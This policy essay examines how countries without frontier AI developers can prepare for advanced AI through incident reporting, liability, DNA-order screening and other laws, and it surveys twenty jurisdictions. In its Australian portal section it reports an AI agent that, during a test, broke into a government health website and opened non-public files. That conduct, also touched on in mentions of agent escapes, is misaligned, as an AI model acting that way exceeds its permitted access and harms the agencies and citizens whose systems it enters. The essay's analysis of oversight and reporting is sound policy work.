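The project's defenders can reply that it would start behind the leading developers and so put little pressure on them for years. Public owners might also accept slower releases and more inspection than shareholders would. A coalition with its own capable model would have more to offer in negotiations and could check the American companies' safety claims against its own experience.

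These replies are strongest while the project is behind, but the taxpayers who fund it will want it to catch up. After spending $500bn to reach the frontier, governments would find it very hard to pause, especially if they had justified the spending as necessary for national survival. They could reduce this danger by setting conditions for stopping before they began, such as a failed test for loss of control. Even so, a country that shares the fears of Conjecture and ControlAI should probably not help to build such a developer, because it would struggle to persuade others to stop while it was trying to overtake them.

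The project would also change other companies' models only indirectly. Its owners would control how it built its own models, but the US would still have jurisdiction over OpenAI, and China over Moonshot.

### Will a coalition hold together?

Members would want different things from a coalition. Kenya and South Africa want a fair share of AI's benefits, the Emirates profit from hosting American data centres, and the Dutch want to keep selling chip-making machines. ECFR finds that most middle powers have little interest in joint regulation, and cites Japan's innovation-focused law and India's light-touch approach. Both countries are among the markets LaForge and Orr are counting on. ECFR made that judgement before the escapes of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds, but neither Japan nor India was on the Call for Control's official list.

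Dependence on the superpowers also divides members. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A country that relies on the United States for both weapons and AI models has two reasons to side with it in a dispute.

A slower process may also distract governments from powers they already have. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison. Governments can do both, since the European Commission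 can pursue its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic while it negotiates. But Britain has put off its own law until after an international agreement, which is closer to what Spielkamp fears.

Chatham House expects countries to coordinate seriously only after a cross-border crisis. The G20's history partly supports this view. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair it, brought governments together on financial regulation after the 2008 crash, when their banks had just failed. Burnham hopes to do the same for AI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into companies' systems, and two declarations followed in the autumn, seven weeks apart. Burnham's government has since come to suspect that attackers used AI against its work and pensions ministry. But no government has yet agreed to anything that would require a major sacrifice.

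Even if governments act only after a crisis, preparation is still worthwhile because leaders in a hurry tend to adopt whatever text is ready. Standards that AISI publishes this month, or a draft rule that takes effect once enough countries join, might achieve much more in the week after a disaster than in 2027, when they might achieve little. However, some AI disasters might leave governments no time to meet afterwards.

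## How law outside the developer states can prepare a society

A government can prepare its own hospitals, banks and ministries without waiting for a summit or a disaster, and without permission from the United States or China. Anton Leicht, who doubts that the EU would enforce its AI Act against American pressure, thinks most of the effort should go into this preparation. He wrote his January 2026 essay for AI safety advocates (the funders, researchers and campaigners most worried about catastrophic risk), but the argument applies equally to a government with a small budget and few experts.

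### Leicht's case against steering from outside

Leicht argues that outside attempts to steer frontier development are failing and provoking a backlash. Since money, talent and credibility are limited, he concludes that advocates should shift their efforts to resilience at home and national AI strategy.

He cites the repeated delays to the AI Act and the campaign for red lines at the UN as evidence of failure, and suspects that most powerful decision-makers have never heard of the campaign. He expects outside influence to shrink further, and doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European rules for American companies.

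Events since January support him only in part. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and OpenAI has fixed safeguards after British testing. But no outside government is publicly known to have caused a developer to retrain a model. These governments appear to have had little influence so far, though it is too early to rule out more.

The backlash argument rests mostly on Leicht's own observation. He says that American safety advocates now have to deny wanting to import European governance, and that advocates who openly described foreign laws as a way to constrain the United States made treaties harder to get. The first point is plausible, but much of the American opposition would probably exist even without European regulation. For example, the White House helped defeat a Republican state legislator's frontier AI bill in Utah.

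Leicht also says that steering asks a country to use its bargaining power on the world's behalf, so ministers come to see safety advocates as working against the national interest. That argument is less convincing now that AI agents have started breaking into other countries' government websites, because a prime minister whose own systems have been attacked has a self-interested reason to want better containment in California.

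A minister who loses trust in advocates over frontier regulation may also ignore them on cyber defence, and few people are qualified to work on either. However, the same institutions can serve both aims. Britain's AISI can test a model once, tell the developer about a fault and use the same results to warn British businesses. An incident report can help a ministry repair a server and give a regulator evidence against the developer. The two aims still compete for parliamentary time, which limits how many bills can pass.

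Leicht argues that countries outside the United States and China may suffer first. Criminals will target rich populations whose governments have been slow to build defences. If AI replaces workers, much of the income may go to American companies that other governments struggle to tax. Frightened governments might also start wars or cut off chip supplies. Leicht thinks European governments cannot regulate the models, so they would have to fund defences once they understood the danger. The money for cyber defences in Britain's autumn Budget fits that prediction.

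The main objection to preparation is that it does not address the source of the risk. Patched software, for example, might do very little against a superintelligent system that had escaped its developer's control. Leicht answers that governments outside the developer states cannot do much about the source. This is persuasive for a country with a small market and no chokepoint, but less so for the EU, where even a small chance of making every copy of a model safer could justify a lot of work. Leicht also considers it healthy for some organisations to keep pursuing global rules, and thinks stronger middle powers might one day influence development.

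He also overstates how much the two aims compete. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that limits on access to advanced models may provide time but are unlikely to last, and that baseline security must rise across society. Preparation needs time, and delay is worth much more if people use it to prepare.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors (2024), considers how a society can reduce the damage from AI capabilities that have already spread. It divides the measures into three groups. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from doing its initial damage, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

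In an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, for example, the threat of prison may deter the attacker (avoidance), patched software may keep the attacker out (defence), and offline backups may let doctors return to work the next day (remedy). Bernardi and co-authors offer such measures as a complement to controls on how companies develop and release models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoidance prevents half of all attacks, defence stops four-fifths of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed. Only 5 per cent of the original damage remains (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). If better AI then led to eight times as many attempts, the damage would rise to 40 per cent of the original level, so governments need to revisit these laws as AI improves. The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. If an attacker encrypts the hospital's backups along with everything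 else, for example, defence and remedy fail together.

### What each instrument changes

Governments have to set up nearly all of these measures before a shock, including those that only help afterwards.

| Instrument | Before a shock | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Companies settle what counts as an incident and whom to call | Officials learn of it early and warn others | Investigators find the cause, and other firms fix the same fault |
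| Security duties for infrastructure | Operators patch systems and test backups | Fewer services fail | Services recover sooner, and regulators penalise neglect |
| Screening of biological orders | Suppliers check sequences and customers | Suppliers refuse orders linked to the threat | Police can trace past orders |
| Liability | Firms take more care, and insurers demand safeguards | Firms have a reason to stop the harm quickly | Victims get compensation |
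| Emergency powers | Officials agree who decides, and rehearse | Ministers can disconnect systems or send in experts | Parliament reviews the decisions |
| Labour and tax policy | Ministries build payment systems and sources of revenue | Workers keep part of their income | Workers retrain or receive longer support |
| Expert staff in government | Officials follow the technology and plan | Ministers get independent advice | Officials revise the rules |

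**Incident reporting.** *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) sets out three phases. AI companies would first define which events count as incidents, then promptly report any that occur to a government agency, which would help contain them, and finally improve their security. The proposal follows American practice in aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. The analogy is imperfect because an AI company may not notice what its agent did, whereas a plane crash is obvious.

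Existing cyber law mostly makes victims responsible for reporting incidents. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, organisations that provide important services must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty doesn't cover incidents the organisation hasn't noticed.

Australia has widened its critical infrastructure law from cyber threats to all threats, including espionage and physical sabotage, according to a speech published by the Department of Home Affairs (2025). iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes a mandatory advisory on frontier AI that the government has issued to its own agencies. Frontier AI is cutting the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation from days to hours. According to the advisory, agencies should finish patching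 and securing their systems, and do not need the most advanced models to stay protected.

If that is right, a country can do much of this work even when the US government restricts its access to frontier models. The advisory also warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which AI finds flaws faster than agencies can patch them. The basics might no longer be enough if that happens.

Financial regulators have taken a similar approach. On 31 July 2026 the EU's three supervisors for banking, insurance and markets called for a consistent approach to the cyber risks of frontier AI, according to ESMA (2026), the markets supervisor. They outlined measures to help firms prevent, detect and manage attacks, and suggested that national regulators use the statement in their talks with firms. The statement is guidance, but it is backed by the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which already binds banks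 and insurers. Under that law the supervisors also oversee critical technology suppliers, including American cloud companies. A readiness law can therefore reach a foreign firm through the local businesses that depend on that firm.

**DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Many do so voluntarily, but the checks work poorly. When researchers at MIT tested 38 suppliers in 2023 by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 shipped the material. Requiring the checks by law and testing suppliers regularly with such orders should improve on this. But a pandemic can start in a country without such a law, so each country's protection depends partly on the laws of others.

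Liability law can make companies careful without an official specifying every precaution, provided that victims can prove their case. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, points out that it is difficult to assign responsibility for harm because AI systems act partly on their own and are hard to understand. Australian courts have had almost no test cases. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to prove their case by treating software as a product and letting courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. But compensation cannot undo a catastrophe, and the amount owed could exceed everything the company owns.

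Emergency powers mainly save time. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* says that the government will handle major AI incidents under its existing crisis framework, which helps because officials already know it. Ministers can disconnect a compromised domestic network, but they can't switch off a model running in California. Governments may misuse emergency powers, so the law should set time limits and require review by parliament.

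**Labour and tax.** In a downturn, Germany pays part of the wages of employees whose hours have been cut. The scheme covered about six million people at its peak in April 2020, and it worked quickly because the rules and payment systems already existed. Such schemes suit temporary shocks. If AI takes over a job permanently, paying an employer to keep the worker only postpones the loss, and the worker needs income support or a new occupation instead. A government that relies heavily on taxing wages would also have to fund that support just as falling wages reduced its revenue.

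**Expertise** is necessary for all the other instruments. A government needs staff who can read the incident reports, update the list of dangerous sequences and tell a minister whether a company's reassurances are believable. Expert staff are also cheap compared with wage subsidies, so hiring them is a sensible first step for a government that is unsure how soon AGI will come.

### The Australian portal case

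On 18 June 2026 UTC, early on 19 June in Canberra, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia. OpenAI had told the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

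The agent opened non-public files, including parts of the server's programs and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The harm was therefore slight, but the case shows in unusual detail how the time was spent.

| Date in Canberra | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
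| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and alert the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has learned of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese counted 84 days to the email because he started from 18 June.

No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because such deadlines normally start when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If it had been required to monitor agents while they were connected to the internet, it might have caught the breach the same day. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quotes the centre's technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as calling for "real-time oversight"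 of AI and warning that detection after the event will not be enough.

Albanese said the investigation would examine why Services Australia had not noticed the intruder itself, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* describes an earlier report in which the national auditor found the agency's procedures for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective".

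OpenAI attributed its 29-day wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, to 15 August. OpenAI could have sent a short warning by then and a full report after checking the facts. California's SB 53 would probably not have helped, because it covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and reports go to a Californian office.

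OpenAI's reporting policy puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Security can justify delaying publication, because other attackers might use the details, but not delaying notice to the organisation that has to fix the vulnerability.

OpenAI's message was delayed for nine days inside the government. OpenAI had sent it to an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes. Requiring developers to contact a national centre with staff on call, and agencies to pass on serious reports within hours, could have removed nearly all of this delay. The government could make the changes on its own side without a new statute.

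With both the 72-hour deadline and a proper contact point, the Prime Minister's office would have learned of the breach on about 15 August, five weeks before it did on 19 September. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, and anyone else who found the same flaw in that time could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Monitoring and patching matter more than any reporting deadline when attackers act that quickly.

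### Could Australia enforce such duties?

Complying with a reporting duty costs little, so OpenAI would be very unlikely to leave even a fairly small market to avoid one. If OpenAI did not comply, Australia could fine its local business or stop buying its products.

Proof is harder, because OpenAI holds the records of when it learned of the breach. Australia knows what happened in August largely because the company told it. Head Topics reports that the government plans to give companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly. Combined with whistleblower protection and heavy fines for concealment, this could make reporting a breach safer for companies than hiding it.

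Australia would find it much harder to enforce a duty to monitor agents during tests. Its inspectors have no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco, and a rule about how an American company runs its experiments would be more likely to anger the US government, which has already criticised Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. For that part of the delay, Australia depends on American law, the European Commission or the company's concern for its reputation.

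Criminal law has not helped so far. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but these offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. Head Topics, a news aggregator, reports that the police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of whether current laws are adequate. One of its 18 recommendations is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which could apply to a developer that took no reasonable measures to stop its model from causing harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, but they would still need evidence from inside the company to show that its precautions were poor.

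Australia was moving towards a new law before it knew about the breach. The government had earlier chosen to rely on existing legislation. A critic published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, called that choice "a structural gamble". In July 2026 Albanese promised mandatory rules and aimed to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations. The one on incident reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It sets no deadline or start date, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. The government also kept the review's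 findings secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the recommendations address the failure.

The planned law goes well beyond readiness. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a dedicated regulator with significant penalties. The duties under consideration include safety controls throughout a model's development and access for independent evaluators. The Medicare breach has pushed Australia, which has no frontier developer, towards trying to influence development, the opposite of the change Leicht recommends. The reporting duty will probably do more for Australians than the development duties, because Australia can enforce it more easily.

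### How ready is Europe?

In the fullest assessment of a single region, Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe is underprepared for AGI and risks having to choose between deep dependence on foreign systems and economic and strategic decline.

They find that European governments have limited awareness of progress at the frontier. Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, pays much more for electricity than the United States, and attracts little top talent or investment. European industry has been slow to adopt AI. The EU's strategies are increasingly ambitious but do not match the pace of global competition, and the policies of the EU and its member states are fragmented.

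Several of these gaps concern Europe's competitiveness, which the narrower definition of readiness excludes. Under that definition, the most worrying findings are limited awareness and fragmented policy, because 27 governments that prepare separately may each wait for someone else to fund the work.

Negele and colleagues based their judgement on about 300 publications, mostly in English, and stopped collecting them in November 2025. Awareness has probably improved since then, given the Commission's new scientific adviser, its expert panel's meeting on loss of control and the financial supervisors' statement. But these changes mostly concern cybersecurity and regulation, and do little for employment or public finances.

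One modest recommendation is that the President of the European Commission order an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can support international stability.

A report could give scattered officials a common plan, and Draghi's did get attention. But his took about a year to write, and a year later, by one independent count, the EU had fully carried out only about a tenth of his recommendations. If AGI might come by 2030 or sooner, the Commission should start on measures that are useful in almost any future, such as patching public systems and hiring experts, while the report is being written.

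### Evidence that preparation works

Most of the available evidence concerns whether existing law is adequate rather than whether new law helps. In 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors surveyed 64 experts in AI, law, security and public policy about five threats. Its *Horizon 2* (2025) reports that a large majority considered the government's measures inadequate for every threat, rising to more than 93 per cent for loss of control. The experts' median estimate was that loss of control, if it happened, would be "catastrophic", defined as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20bn in costs.

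One of the five threats was an agent that competently pursues a goal its user never intended. The charity gave the example of an agent that is supposed to gather market research but breaks into confidential databases to get it. Ten months later, OpenAI's agent did something very similar with the Medicare portal. That counts in the survey's favour, but Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI act, and people who answer its surveys may be more worried than other experts.

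The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *2025 Review* examined 60 initiatives under the national cyber security strategy and found "clear evidence of impact". But the department was assessing its own government's programme, and the strategy covers cybersecurity in general.

No one appears to have published a measurement of whether a readiness law written for AI has reduced harm in any country without a frontier developer. Many of the laws are too new, and the disasters they are meant for have not happened. Governments could still test parts of the system cheaply. They could repeat the MIT researchers' disguised DNA orders before and after a screening law takes effect. They could also send each agency an unannounced mock report of an AI break-in and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act. Such a drill might have shown Services Australia, before OpenAI's email arrived, that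 the inbox was checked only once a day.

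## What twenty non-developer jurisdictions have enacted

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a working paper that counts the requirements in AI laws across twenty jurisdictions outside the developer states: the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

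They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

1. Systemic risk assessment, in which someone has to look for dangers that could disrupt a whole sector or cause harm on a similar scale.
2. Evaluation and verification, in which someone tests a model or checks a claim about it.
3. Prohibitions, together with any arrangements for detecting breaches.
4. Serious incident reporting, in which someone has to notify another body after harm has occurred.

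By the cut-off date of 30 July 2026, the team had found 382 provisions in 101 relevant documents, including statutes, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. The team also recorded 205 "confirmed absences", cases where it had completed a fixed search of official sources and found nothing. This distinguishes a country that has no rule from one that nobody has checked. South Africa had no rules in any area, because its government had withdrawn the only candidate, a draft national policy, in April. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas allow at most 80 gaps in a country's law, so most of the 205 absences presumably record that a particular document lacked a rule.

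The paper is a draft and has not been peer reviewed. Anthropic's Claude Opus helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each of those against the original text. That check should catch invented rules better than missed ones, although outside experts also reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The four areas come partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well.

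### Few of the rules are binding

The paper's table of results shows fifteen jurisdictions with rules in at least three areas if only each country's own law counts, and sixteen if EU law also counts for Germany. The abstract gives sixteen and the conclusion gives fifteen. Eleven jurisdictions cover all four areas, but France and Germany are among them only because EU law applies there. Only five jurisdictions (the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil) have more than one provision in every area.

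Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU, with 26, and Brazil, with 18, account for more than half of these. By the paper's count, ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | In binding law | On incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | 2 |
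| India | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | 1 |

A provision here usually means one section of a document, so a long guideline can score higher than a short, strict statute. The twelve binding British provisions come from two laws, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models. South Korea has far fewer provisions than Britain but requires more of developers.

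Non-binding guidance can also change how firms behave. The UAE central bank's guidance on AI is not formally law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, a consumer agency only recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and chatbots on shopping sites now identify themselves. The figure of 22 per cent therefore probably understates the pressure on firms that a government already supervises. That pressure has little effect on OpenAI or Moonshot, because most of these regulators do not supervise them.

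### Why older institutions do most of the work

Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some responsibility for these rules. Governments created only 31 of them specifically for AI. The rest are mostly existing ministries, financial regulators and data protection authorities.

Using an existing regulator is quick, because it already has powers over the firms and a system for receiving reports. But existing reporting duties cover only the events they were written for, so if an AI model causes harm without a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment, nobody may have to report it. The Medicare break-in, which apparently exposed no patient records, was nearly such a case.

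A government can collect reports of AI misuse through its existing reporting systems. India's cyber emergency agency lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that firms should report within six hours. Israel's money-laundering authority tells financial firms to file a report if they suspect someone has used generative AI or a deepfake for fraud.

The reliance on older law also affects what countries prohibit. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 concern how someone uses AI (for example, to make sexual images of children), 24 concern what a system can do (for example, copy itself) and 13 concern a harmful result. Legislators can ban the making of such images by extending an existing criminal offence, but they usually have no older law to extend when they ban a capability. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

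This matters for prevention because a developer can test for a capability before release, whereas police can usually act only after a harmful use. The researchers found just one prohibition on AI that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Attackers can still be prosecuted under ordinary laws against hacking and biological weapons, but those laws don't regulate the models.

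### Testing and reporting duties

Evaluation is one of the most common subjects, with 136 provisions, but only six are in binding law. Ninety allow the organisation responsible for a model or system to do the assessment itself. Most provisions also do not define what counts as passing.

According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the main text counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as one. The discrepancy probably arises because Article 30 requires companies only to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified in advance. The duty is binding in form, but a company could satisfy it without completing any test.

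Incident reporting is the weakest area, with 27 provisions. An enforceable reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions contain both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report problems with their own use of generative AI within 72 hours. The paper's text treats the Brazilian resolution as binding, though its reference list labels it "soft law". Outside the EU, no law in the sample requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

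### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has gone further than any other country in the sample. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and has three main parts, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Companies must label AI-generated content. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as transport and finance, must protect the people it affects. Developers of the most powerful models must take safety measures and report the results to the government.

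Korea's extra duties for powerful models apply only to models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations, are state of the art, and meet a test of severity. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's extra duties but not Korea's. In January the Korean government believed that no model anywhere met its conditions, though newer models may have changed that.

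The Act binds developers and service operators, including foreign companies that serve Korean users, but not people who merely use AI tools, as Cho (2026) explains in *Could you be fined for AI content?* A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any of four conditions, which the lawyer 이 (2026) sets out in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*:

- revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680m) in the previous year
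- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year
- an earlier fine under a particular clause of the Act

OpenAI and Google both qualify, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The representative submits the results of a developer's safety measures and helps keep its documents accurate. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the Act treats the violation as the developer's own.

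The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and officials generally order a company to correct the problem before fining it. Failing to appoint a representative carries a flat fine of 20 million won. The government also promised at least a year without investigations or penalties, so nobody yet knows how it will enforce the Act.

The representative may therefore be more useful than the threat of a fine, because officials have someone in Korea to question. A representative who deals regularly with the ministry would also know where to send an urgent warning, unlike the person at OpenAI who chose the public inbox in Australia. But the Act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. When the researchers finished, the government was consulting on a rule that might add one for the most powerful models.

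The Act may burden small Korean firms more than it burdens OpenAI. In a survey of 101 local AI startups, 98 per cent had no system for complying (Mok, 2026, *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*). The ministry can also take up to 60 days to decide whether a product counts as high-impact, which could delay a launch.

Korea is also using consumer law. On 18 November its Fair Trade Commission told large overseas platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint a representative by 21 January under the country's e-commerce law (Lee 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*). The representative will handle consumer disputes and questions from the regulator. The commission can investigate companies that do not comply, but it is allowing a three-month grace period.

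### Japan relies on guidance and purchasing

Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. It sets no fines and does not require foreign developers to appoint a representative. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rules in their four areas, presumably because the Act does not single out general-purpose models or impose duties specific to their risks.

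Japan sets firmer conditions on the generative AI its government buys. Under a guideline revised in June 2026, suppliers must complete checklists and show that their systems meet set requirements. The purchaser's checks include one before release and another after any major update to the model. A supplier that fails can lose the contract, so the guideline can affect an American company even though Japan does not claim to regulate its laboratory. It applies only to companies that want to sell to the Japanese government, but ministries handle some of the data and services that most need protecting.

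### Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would regulate systems according to their risk and empower an authority to supervise them, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*. It would ban systems including autonomous weapons and those that predict crimes from someone's personality, according to Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara*. The Senate's version allows fines of up to R$50 million per violation, capped for companies at 2 per cent of their turnover in Brazil.

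The Senate approved the bill in December 2024. The president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, promised a vote there in June 2026, according to Correio Braziliense's *Câmara vai votar projeto que restringe poder das big techs* (2026). He then postponed it to seek agreement with the Senate, as Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*.

The responsible committee had still not received its lead deputy's opinion by 5 November, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the bill's rules would take effect 730 days after publication, so if Brazil published the law in January 2027, they would apply from around the start of 2029. The Rio Times adds that it is unsettled whether the bill would apply to American developers.

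Brazil's binding AI rules come mostly from institutions regulating their own fields. The National Council of Justice requires courts to assess the AI they use and have those assessments audited. The electoral court has rules for people who distribute AI-generated campaign material. These rules may protect defendants and voters, but they place no duty on the companies that train the models.

Kenya's AI bill of February 2026 and Nigeria's digital economy bill of 2025 are more ambitious. Both would require providers to assess risks and would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Kenya's bill would also create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Nigeria's contains no prohibitions and no duty to report incidents. Neither bill had passed by 30 July. Even if they pass, developers are unlikely to change a model for markets this small, though either country might obtain a risk assessment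 already written for the EU.

### What the count can reveal about readiness

Most of the measures that prepare a society were outside the study's scope. The study did not cover wage subsidies, tax or support for adopting AI, and it excluded defence and national security. It also generally left out laws that apply regardless of technology, such as a duty on hospitals to secure their computers. South Africa's empty record therefore does not show that it is the least prepared country in the sample, and a country that has published rules in all four areas could still have hospitals with unpatched computers.

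The researchers recorded what the documents require, but not whether anyone complies or whether the requirements reduce harm. The record is also becoming outdated. Australia, for example, has since accepted recommendations that may lead to a mandatory reporting law.

The study gives clearer evidence about whether governments would learn of a serious AI failure. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own, though EU law imposes one in France and Germany. None of the twenty has a body responsible for comparing reports across all models and sectors. If the same model caused small failures in a bank, a clinic and a power company, each of three regulators might treat the failure it saw as an isolated fault.

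Schwab and colleagues argue that these countries have already made the change Anton Leicht recommends, because most of their rules concern how people use AI rather than how developers build it. Most of the rules do cover use, but labeling deepfakes, for example, does little to keep hospitals running. Preparation also needs money and trained staff, which the study did not measure.

### Gaps a country can close alone

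Governments could fix many of these laws without a treaty, in several cases by adding one missing part. A country with a vague reporting duty could add a trigger, a deadline and a penalty, and one with a prohibition that nobody monitors could name someone to check for breaches. Dubai's financial free zone did something similar in 2026, when it created a certification scheme to support restrictions on AI that it had adopted in 2023.

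Of the eleven jurisdictions with a testing institute, only the EU has given it power to act on what it finds. An institute like Britain's could lose some voluntary cooperation if it had such powers. A government could reduce that risk by leaving the institute as it is and requiring an existing regulator, such as the one for banks, to respond when the institute reports a serious fault.

A country that cannot penalise a foreign developer could also collect incident reports and share them with the AI Office, which can act against the developer in Europe. Kenya is well placed to try this because it belongs to the international network of testing institutes and its national strategy already promises a reporting channel. But the office would decide which cases to pursue, and it would probably start with those that had harmed Europeans.

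## What preparation at home cannot secure

A country that closed all of these gaps would still depend on decisions made in Washington, Beijing and a handful of companies. It could lose access to the best AI models, lose much of its tax revenue, or be harmed by an accident in a laboratory it has no authority over. How much this matters depends largely on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of the cheap ones.

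### Losing access to the best models

The US export controls of June 2026 came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, give this timing in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026).

Suddenly losing access to an AI model does the most harm where an organisation has rebuilt its work around that model and no longer employs the people who used to do the work. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a hypothetical Latin American country that runs its power grid, ports and soy exports on foreign AI platforms. A diplomatic or commercial dispute could cut off updates to those platforms and disrupt the country's food exports.

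A company can also withhold a service without a government order. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink there (Gupta, 2026, *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*), and Ukraine could not compel him to do so.

The best counterargument is that most users don't need the most capable model. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most work in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping. A port could switch to a slightly older open model and lose little. This is much less true of cyber defence, where the attacker may have the newer model.

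### Wages at home, profits abroad

When AI replaces workers, their government loses the tax on their wages. It can tax the resulting profits only if they stay in the country.

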